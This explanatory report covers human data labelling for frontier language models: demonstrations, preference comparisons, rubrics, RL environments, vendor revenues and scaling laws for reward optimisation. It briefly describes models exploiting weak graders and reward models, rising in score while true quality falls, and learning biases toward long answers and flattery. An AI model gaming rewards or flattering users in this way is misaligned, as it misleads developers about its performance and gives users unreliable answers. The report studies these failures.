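# Human data labelling for frontier AI models: how demand grows, how quality is controlled, and what label errors do

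## How human judgements enter the training of a language model

Data labelling is the human work of writing examples and making judgements that developers use to train or test AI models. Each example or judgement is a label, whether it is a single click or a graded essay. The people who produce labels are called annotators, whatever their pay or expertise. Annotators usually work through a vendor, a company that recruits them and sells their labels to developers.

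Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and most human labels enter at this stage.

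A medical question from the data of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the vendor Scale AI, can show how human judgements enter training. A 50-year-old man weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit (a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks) of 40 units. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer includes this calculation but recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can itself do harm.

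### Written demonstrations

The simplest label is a demonstration. The annotator reads the question and writes the answer that a good assistant would give, and the two texts together form the record. The training step, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-word prediction as pretraining, but trains the model only on predicting the words of the answer. The model becomes more likely to produce that answer, and others like it, after a question of this kind. The procedure doesn't test whether the answer is right, so if the annotator had stopped at 780, training would have moved the model towards 780 in the same way.

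*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts, which are the inputs users type in. Vendors now sell more elaborate versions of this data. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine, which appears in Chinese as 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some of these annotators write an ideal answer and then explain every step towards it, like a chatbot thinking aloud, so that the model can imitate the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

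Writing demonstrations is also the task in which models have displaced people the most. Lambert judges that strong models now write better answers at scale than most human writers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Preference comparisons and the reward model

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. So in the second form of labelling, the annotator sees the question with two answers from the model and picks the better one. For example, the annotator picks answer A, the reference answer above, over answer B, which quotes all the patient's values and calculates 780 mEq correctly but recommends giving the whole amount within four hours.

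The record of that choice, a preference comparison, contains little information. Many interfaces let the annotator mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The record also leaves out the annotator's reasons, and it doesn't show that A is correct, since both answers may be wrong and one of them less so. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at once, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs.

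No developer can put a person in front of every answer a model produces during training. Instead it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the annotator would have picked. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, connects those numbers to choices:

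P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1.5)), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A single reward score therefore can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

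For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty over all comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

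In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations, to guard against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

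The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. The annotators who had supplied the data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Even so, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

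### Rubrics

A comparison records that A won but not why, so the reward model has to infer the reason. According to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an English extract from Dzieza's report, developers wanted more than this because training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Few other kinds of work come with such a test, so developers began paying professionals to write tests for them.

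The result is a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading answers to one task. The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. The two essential ones are that the answer applies the formula correctly and recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. The three important ones are that it explains why the first correction is only partial, shows the calculation before adjusting the dose, and uses the patient's weight, pH and other blood values. One optional criterion concerns what the base deficit means, and one "pitfall" applies to answers that leave out the risk of overcorrection.

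During training, a second language model, the judge, checks the answer against each criterion and marks the criterion met or unmet. The reward is the summed weight of the criteria met divided by the summed weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The weights for this question add up to 5.3. Answer B earns 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the patient's data, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

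Answer B might instead score 0.45, because the criterion about showing the calculation also mentions the adjusted dose. Answer B shows the calculation but omits the dose, and a lenient judge might still give it the 0.7. Answer A, the reference answer, omits two of the blood values in the rubric, so a strict judge would give it 0.87 even though the rubric was derived from it. The ranking stays the same in this case, but small faults in wording change the reward.

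The rules experts work under are meant to prevent this. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of test questions on pancreatic cancer, requires each criterion to be a complete sentence that earns full credit or none. "Discuss with oncologist" is too vague; the criterion must say that the response should recommend discussing the case with an oncologist. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a test of the finished rubric. A clinician compares several AI-written medical notes, marks the best and the worst, and then writes the rubric. The rubric counts as valid only if, over repeated automatic scorings, the worst note's highest score is below the best note's lowest.

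A language model, not a physician, wrote the bicarbonate rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had it write rubrics from reference answers, then trained a small model on the scores. They tested the small model on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It scored 35.9% after training with rubrics, compared with 23.9% when the judge simply rated answers from 1 to 10. When the judge was given the reference answer but no rubric, the model scored 31.7%, so the reference answer alone was enough for about two-thirds of the gain.

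Rubrics can also help where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps even when the final answer is correct. A check of the final answer alone would miss those steps.

### Reinforcement learning environments

Much professional work involves taking actions, which an answer in a chat window tests poorly. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with tools and an automatic grader, in which the model learns by trial and error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the parts of one such task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer where the model acts), a program that checks the outcome, and a reference solution that the program accepts.

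For the acidotic patient, the environment might be a mock hospital records system. The instruction is to review the blood results and enter a treatment order. The model opens files, reads values and fills in a form. The grader inspects the list of orders and returns a reward of 1 if it finds 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours, and 0 otherwise. People may supply every part of this, including the fictional patient.

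A usable grader must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in the completed state, a condition that *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate computer screens, states formally. This condition is weak, because a grader that accepted any bicarbonate order would meet it and still reward the model for ordering 780. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage to test whether the grader captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference solution. The people Epoch AI interviewed about these environments consistently named resistance to such gaming as a mark of quality.

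Writing all this by hand is expensive, and both *UI-Mate* and *K2-Horizon* automate much of it. When people do the work, it can involve teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-playing an office, which Mercor, one of the vendors, calls world-building. According to 科技迷M, a team gets its own email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents about a business question, such as whether an invented mining company should go into data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers for them.

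Tasks such as making a slide deck need rubrics because they have no single correct final state. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that developers use the same environments to test and train models, and that the grade is also the reward in training. A badly written criterion can therefore mislead a developer about a model's performance and also distort the training of the next model.

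### Adversarial prompts and test questions

Some annotators try to make the model fail. Vendors use the word "stumper" for a request that the current model cannot handle. With the bicarbonate question, an annotator might give the weight in pounds, bury the base deficit in a page of irrelevant results, or pose as a relative who insists that the doctor has already approved the full 780. Each record contains the prompt and the failed answer, and often a rubric for a good answer. Developers use these prompts to look for dangerous behaviour and gaps in ability, and can either keep them as tests or use them for training.

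A test question looks much like a training example. The annotator writes the question and an answer key or rubric, and the developer keeps both out of the training data. The label affects which version of the model the developer keeps and what the developer believes about that version, but it doesn't directly change any model.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divided the work of building its benchmark among 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Two set the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Every criterion that made a medical claim had to cite at least one traceable source.

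### From the developer to the annotator

In 2022, there were few intermediaries between OpenAI and its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. OpenAI's researchers screened the contractors, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Larger purchases involve more people between the developer and the annotators. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor finds annotators itself or through recruiting firms and other subcontractors. Labels arrive in weekly batches, and the developer expects to discard more labels from the early batches, while both sides work out what it wants.

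The annotator sees little of this. One woman in Dzieza's report found Mercor through a job advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles. According to 科技迷M, her managers spoke only of "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Her finished work went to reviewers. An annotator in that position cannot ask the developer what an ambiguous instruction meant, and the developer may never learn that anyone found it ambiguous.

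Instructions matter because they affect every annotator's labels at once. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator who followed these instructions could therefore compare the same two answers in both stages and choose a different one each time.

### Random and systematic error

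Suppose that every annotator, on careful reflection, would prefer the cautious answer A, but that in one comparison out of five they choose B because they are tired or click the wrong button. Mistakes like these, which are independent from label to label and so average out, are called random label error. A majority vote of five annotators would be wrong only about 6% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such comparisons would still score A higher than B, by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, although the gap would be larger without the errors.

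Suppose that seven in ten annotators take B's firm, single figure as a sign of competence and so prefer B. This is systematic label error, a mistake that many annotators make in the same direction. The fitted difference becomes ln(0.3/0.7), or -0.85, and the reward model now steers the language model towards the full dose. Adding another thousand annotators from the same pool would make the estimate of -0.85 more precise but would not correct the error.

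Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise (random error) and low in bias (systematic error), while labels from AI models are the reverse. "Low" must be relative here, since Lambert also lists biases that models pick up from human preference data, including a tendency towards long answers and flattery.

The effect of a labelling error also depends on the form of the label. A misread comparison spoils one record among thousands, but if an annotator mistypes a drug dose in a rubric, the judge will use the wrong dose to grade every answer the model gives to that question.

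## How much expert labelling AI developers buy, and why demand grew

Between 2022 and 2026, AI developers moved from buying quick judgements by general annotators to buying long tasks written by doctors, lawyers and bankers. They publish little about these purchases. The best evidence for the early years comes from developers' papers describing how they trained a particular model. For 2025 and 2026, it comes mostly from the vendors' finances.

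### From general annotators to professionals

About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. They had to pass a screening test but did not need a particular profession. The test measured, among other things, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers'. The project used 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and about 33,000 for rankings. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so the rankings yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference comparisons.

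Meta bought labels on a larger scale a year later. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports about 1.4 million preference comparisons. For demonstrations, Meta set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and got better results from a much smaller number written by its own vendors' annotators. It stopped collecting these demonstrations at 27,540.

The expert-built datasets of 2025 are much smaller than Meta's set of comparisons. For OpenAI's HealthBench, Arora and colleagues (2025) recruited 262 physicians who had between them practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, built GDPval, which tests models on the documents, spreadsheets and presentations that professionals produce at work. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, written by professionals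 with an average of 14 years of experience. GDPval has roughly a thousandth as many items as Meta's set, but each task takes a professional about seven hours, so completing them all once would take more than 9,000 hours.

These four counts show who did the work and how long an item took. They can't be compared as a single series, because the first two describe training data and the last two describe tests, which can be much smaller.

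Descriptions of the work in 2026 are available, but few counts are. 科技迷M describes one Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, with each item taking hours. 科技迷M also puts developers' total spending on such criteria in the billions of dollars. Developers also began buying the software in which models practise. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds imitations of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. An imitation of Slack is of little use for training until somebody writes tasks and graders for it, so buying such software tends to create more work for experts.

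### What the vendors' revenues measure

Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The $2 billion in revenue that Mercor reported that June was annualised revenue, or run rate, rather than money it had received. The Information defines run rate as typically the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $2 billion means about $167 million in June alone. The other five months must then have averaged about $89 million, so both figures can be right for a company growing this fast.

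Most published figures for Mercor are run rates. The Mercor figures in the table come from SiliconANGLE (2025), which relays TechCrunch reporting; *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026); and *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, a private research firm that makes its own estimates.

| Date | Mercor's annualised gross revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
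| March 2025 | $100 million | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | over $450 million | SiliconANGLE |
| End of 2025 | $760 million (estimate) | Sacra |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | Lazarus |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | Sacra |

NDTV gives $500 million for a slightly later date in 2025, which fits the table, but the sources disagree about when the run rate reached $1 billion. Lazarus puts it at $1 billion "last year", well above Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025. Foody told Lazarus that it rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, which would place the $1 billion mark in early 2026.

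Outlets also introduce errors when they repeat one another's reports. The Information reported that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. A Chinese summary, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), describes this as 70% year-on-year growth, which would make the growth look far slower than it was.

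Mercor reports gross revenue, which counts everything its customers pay, including the money it passes on to annotators. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, 茄子 reports from the same documents. Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work) was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At that second-quarter margin, Mercor would keep about $660 million of $2 billion in revenue, whereas a software company might keep most of it. Zeff's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports Mercor's defence that audit firms recommend this way of counting and that its competitors Surge AI and Scale AI use it too. The gross figure is more useful for estimating demand because it measures what developers spend.

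Other vendors have grown too. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and started selling AI training work only in 2025. Its annualised gross revenue from that work was between $5 million and $10 million after a few months, $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion later that year, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Surge and Scale were already large. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge's 2024 revenue was more than $1 billion and Scale's was $870 million.

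Some of a vendor's growth is business that moved from another vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Several customers then reportedly stopped working with Scale, and SiliconANGLE suggests that this partly explains Mercor's rise. A developer's orders for labels reveal what it is trying to improve, so it has reason to avoid a vendor half-owned by a rival. But switching can't explain all the growth, because Mercor added about $1.9 billion in annualised revenue between March 2025 and June 2026, more than twice Scale's revenue for all of 2024, and Handshake was growing at the same time.

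Only a few companies buy expert labelling, so a change of plan at one of them could move the whole market. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to investors as top customers, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026 and, as 茄子 relays from Wired, had not resumed it by July. Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach. Both accounts can be true only if Foody does not count Meta as a frontier lab, or if the suspension had ended by the time he spoke.

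### How many people, and at what price

Mercor says about 30,000 experts work for it each week, according to 科技迷M. That is far fewer than the more than five million experts in its network whom Foody describes as "getting paid" to train models. Scale advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, but this too is probably the number it could call on rather than the number working.

In January 2026, Mercor reported on its website that it paid experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*). A Mercor spokesperson told Angelo that the company had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Payments have since risen to about $3.7 million a day, taking them as two-thirds of June's revenue. If the average hourly rate has not changed, that would buy about 300,000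 hours a week, or ten hours for each of 30,000 people. This is equivalent to about 7,500 full-time workers, a modest workforce for a company valued at $20 billion.

Pay varies widely around the average. The Mercor listings that Angelo examined ran from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Credentials explain only part of the variation, because vendors pay very different rates for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the typical rates that vendors advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026 the rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge, 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. For the typical kind of work, the highest-paying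 vendor offered 4.35 times as much as the lowest. An advertised rate doesn't guarantee that any work is available, and projects can stop without warning.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand because it also rises when developers switch to more expensive labellers. If a developer replaces an hour of general annotation at $20 with an hour of a lawyer's time at $200, its spending rises tenfold while the hours stay the same and the number of labels probably falls. Part of the growth in the table must come from this change in price, but it is unclear how much, since no vendor publishes its hours or output alongside its revenue.

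### Labels and computing power

An AI developer's largest expense is compute, the computing power used to train models and run them for customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an estimate by Josh You for the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That pace would bring annual spending close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Two other reports together give a similar quarterly figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of revenue, which works out at $9.7 billion. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

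Mercor's run rate has grown faster than that, rising more than fourfold in the nine months to June 2026. But a young company taking customers from a rival often outgrows its market, so this doesn't show that spending on labels is growing faster than spending on compute.

The difference in size between labelling and compute spending is clearer. Mercor's run rate in June and Handshake's later in 2026 add up to about $3 billion. With the 2024 revenues of Surge and Scale, the total is still under $5 billion, about an eighth of what Anthropic alone was spending on compute by the third quarter. This sum is crude because it mixes dates and leaves out smaller vendors and annotators whom developers hire directly. But it also includes revenue from every customer of these four large vendors, and correcting its faults is unlikely to close the gap.

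It would be better to compare the two budgets within one company. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, is an obvious place to look for its data costs. Mowshowitz's long commentary on the prospectus opens with ten takeaways, one of which puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but none concerns data costs. Older figures set an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on human data in 2025. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates the company's total spending that year at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them. The remaining $2.9 billion covered human data, salaries and all other costs.

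### Does demand grow with the size of the model?

People in the industry often suggest that bigger models need more human data. Foody makes a similar claim about capability rather than size, writing that "as models grow more capable, the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds." He offered no measurements, and he wrote this while announcing that investors had put $750 million into a company that sells such knowledge.

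No published law appears to give the number of human labels that a model of a given size requires. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) gives a well-known law for pretraining text, but it does not cover preference comparisons or rubrics. It found that a developer with a fixed compute budget should scale pretraining text in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The next section covers what more labels do for a given model.

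There is little published evidence that developers buy more labels for larger models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on the same human-labelled data. Meta did the same with its Llama 2 chat models, which had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers evidently didn't buy labels in proportion to parameter count, though the largest models might still have benefited from more.

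Size has also become a poor guide to how capable a model is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. Training operations depend on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so they don't measure size directly. Still, we can't simply assume that developers need more labels because they build larger and therefore more capable models. Fourfold growth in Anthropic's compute spending also doesn't mean that its models quadruple in size each year, since the money also pays for experiments and for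 answering customers' questions.

A link between demand and capability is easier to defend. Vendors want tasks that the current model fails. To get one usable task, an expert must write two on average if the model fails half of them, but ten if it fails one in ten, and each probably takes longer to invent. The cost of a usable task therefore rises as the model improves, whatever the model's size. Spending could rise while the number of finished tasks stays flat or falls.

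Reinforcement learning adds to the effect because it uses tasks up. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares each reward with the group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375. The successes are above it and the failures below, so training pushes the model towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. Once all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the task. A weaker model could still learn from it, but the developer now needs harder tasks. This seems the best explanation of why developers keep buying from vendors, when one large purchase might otherwise have been enough.

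Developers have also been extending their models to more occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations and finds public tests for 208 of them, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The tests touch 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. Mercor has an obvious interest in showing how much remains to be done, and the map excludes public tests that models have already mastered and whatever developers have bought privately.

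Filling those gaps with tests alone would not cost much, even if we take the gaps at face value. At GDPval's density of 30 tasks per occupation, covering 923 occupations would take 27,690 tasks. Professionals could complete them in about 194,000 hours, at seven hours each. Mercor's contractors work more hours than that in a week, by the estimate above, and allowing three times as long for writing and reviewing would bring the total to about two weeks. So most of the money must be going to something else, most likely training data.

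Developers buy expert labelling partly to get knowledge that employers will not sell them. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that most of Mercor's contractors are former employees of law firms, investment banks and other businesses that guard their data closely. A bank can refuse to share its files, but it cannot stop a former analyst from explaining how to judge a financial model. However, it is hard to ensure that contractors share only their skills and not their former employers' secrets. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen".

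Competition increases demand further because rival developers don't share the data they buy. If five companies each want a model that can review contracts, lawyers may write five similar sets of tasks. New buyers also add to demand. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants to sell to Chinese model developers among others, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

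Other trends reduce demand. Models already write most demonstrations better than people do, and they are taking over parts of grading too. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect reinforcement learning environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks. However, people still write many of the tasks in those environments. Mercor also expects to depend less on its present customers. It has told investors that AI start-ups and large corporations will bring in more revenue than foundation model companies by 2028, and that foundation model companies will account for less than a third of the total by 2030.

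## How model quality changes with the number of labels

A scaling law for labels relates the number of labels a developer collects to the quality of the resulting model. With a reliable one, a developer could judge whether another 100,000 preference comparisons are worth buying. Researchers have had scaling laws for pretraining since 2020. As a model trains on more text, its average error in predicting the next token falls as a power law, so each doubling of the text removes the same fraction of the error that more text can remove.

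Labels are harder to fit into a formula than pretraining data, which the pretraining laws measure by a single number, the count of tokens. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that one number isn't enough for reinforcement learning, where a developer can add environments, tasks or repeated attempts, each with a different cost and effect. With preference comparisons, the quality of the final answers depends on how hard the developer trains against the reward model as well as on the number of comparisons.

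### Overoptimisation with a simulated annotator

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can train against a reward model before the answers get worse. This would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they simulated the annotator with the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

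They used the small reward models for reinforcement learning and for a simpler method called best-of-n. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

In both cases they used KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the new model's answers, where p is the probability that the new model gives an answer, q is the probability that the original model gives it, and log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 for a model that has not changed. A model that always gives the same answer, which the original gave one time in a hundred, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n - (n - 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9.

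Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in true reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-n, the gain is at first close to αd, so it rises with the square root of the KL divergence. As d grows, the second term slows this rise and then reverses it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. This fall, while the small reward model's score keeps rising, is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

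Answer length illustrates how the decline can happen. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and it continues to do so for answers far longer than any in that data, where extra words no longer help. In these experiments, InstructGPT's penalty for moving too far from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

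With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. α and β did not follow a simple formula as the dataset grew, so there was still no law relating the number of comparisons to the true reward.

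The fitted curve suggests an advantage to collecting labels in stages. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each stage. If the constants stay the same, summing the reinforcement learning formula over the stages gives an extra gain of βd log k. Fresh comparisons help because they cover the kinds of answer the model has started to give. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it.

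### The square-root-log law

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed the missing law. The paper treats training as selecting from a large stock of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Annotators first compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt that will follow. When the prompt arrives, each answer is relevant to it with probability p.

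The original model picks a relevant answer without regard to its reward, and so earns μ on average. The trained model can use all M labels to choose better, but its average KL divergence from the original cannot exceed a budget, K. The gain is the trained model's average true reward minus μ. Aouad and colleagues proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in braces. The gain can therefore run out for lack of training or for lack of labels.

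The proof handles these limits separately. For the training budget, the starting point is that the original model's choices have nothing to do with the rewards, so very good answers turn up only as often as the normal distribution allows. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far a change of size K can raise the average. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term shrinks as t grows, and the second gets larger. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

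M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the model can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Counting an average answer as one more option, the labels can raise the expected reward above μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

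This second step uses only the number of answers that annotators have looked at, so it would give the same ceiling even if they had reported the exact true reward of every answer instead of picking winners. The law is so flat because exceptional answers are rare, and a developer has to look at many more answers to find one slightly better than the best so far.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to the ceiling by choosing about √(2M) answers and having annotators compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this produces a complete ranking of 774 answers. The model then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. Random label errors lower the gain but don't change the form of the law.

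### What the law implies for buying labels

If we ignore p and the other constants, the ceiling grows as √(log M). The natural logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. To double the ceiling, a developer would have to quadruple log M, which means raising M to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

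Smaller improvements also require many more comparisons. Raising the ceiling by 10% from its level at 300,000 comparisons takes about 4.2 million, or 14 times as many. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 were about seven times the lowest estimate for InstructGPT, and by this formula, that difference would raise the ceiling by about 8%.

Ignoring p makes the law look somewhat flatter than it is. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.4. Nobody knows what p is for a real collection of prompts.

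The law also implies that K should be about log(1 + 2pM). If K is lower, the developer has paid for labels that it isn't fully using. If K is higher, more training cannot raise the ceiling, and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that true quality may fall. The training budget should therefore grow with log M. Doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the K worth using, and doubling n in best-of-n uses up about that much.

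The formula levels off and never falls. To show that the ceiling is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues assumed an ideal reward model, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the labels. Training against such a model does no harm. Real reward models cause overoptimisation because they make mistakes that the ideal one does not, and the theory does not include those mistakes.

### How well the experiment supports the law

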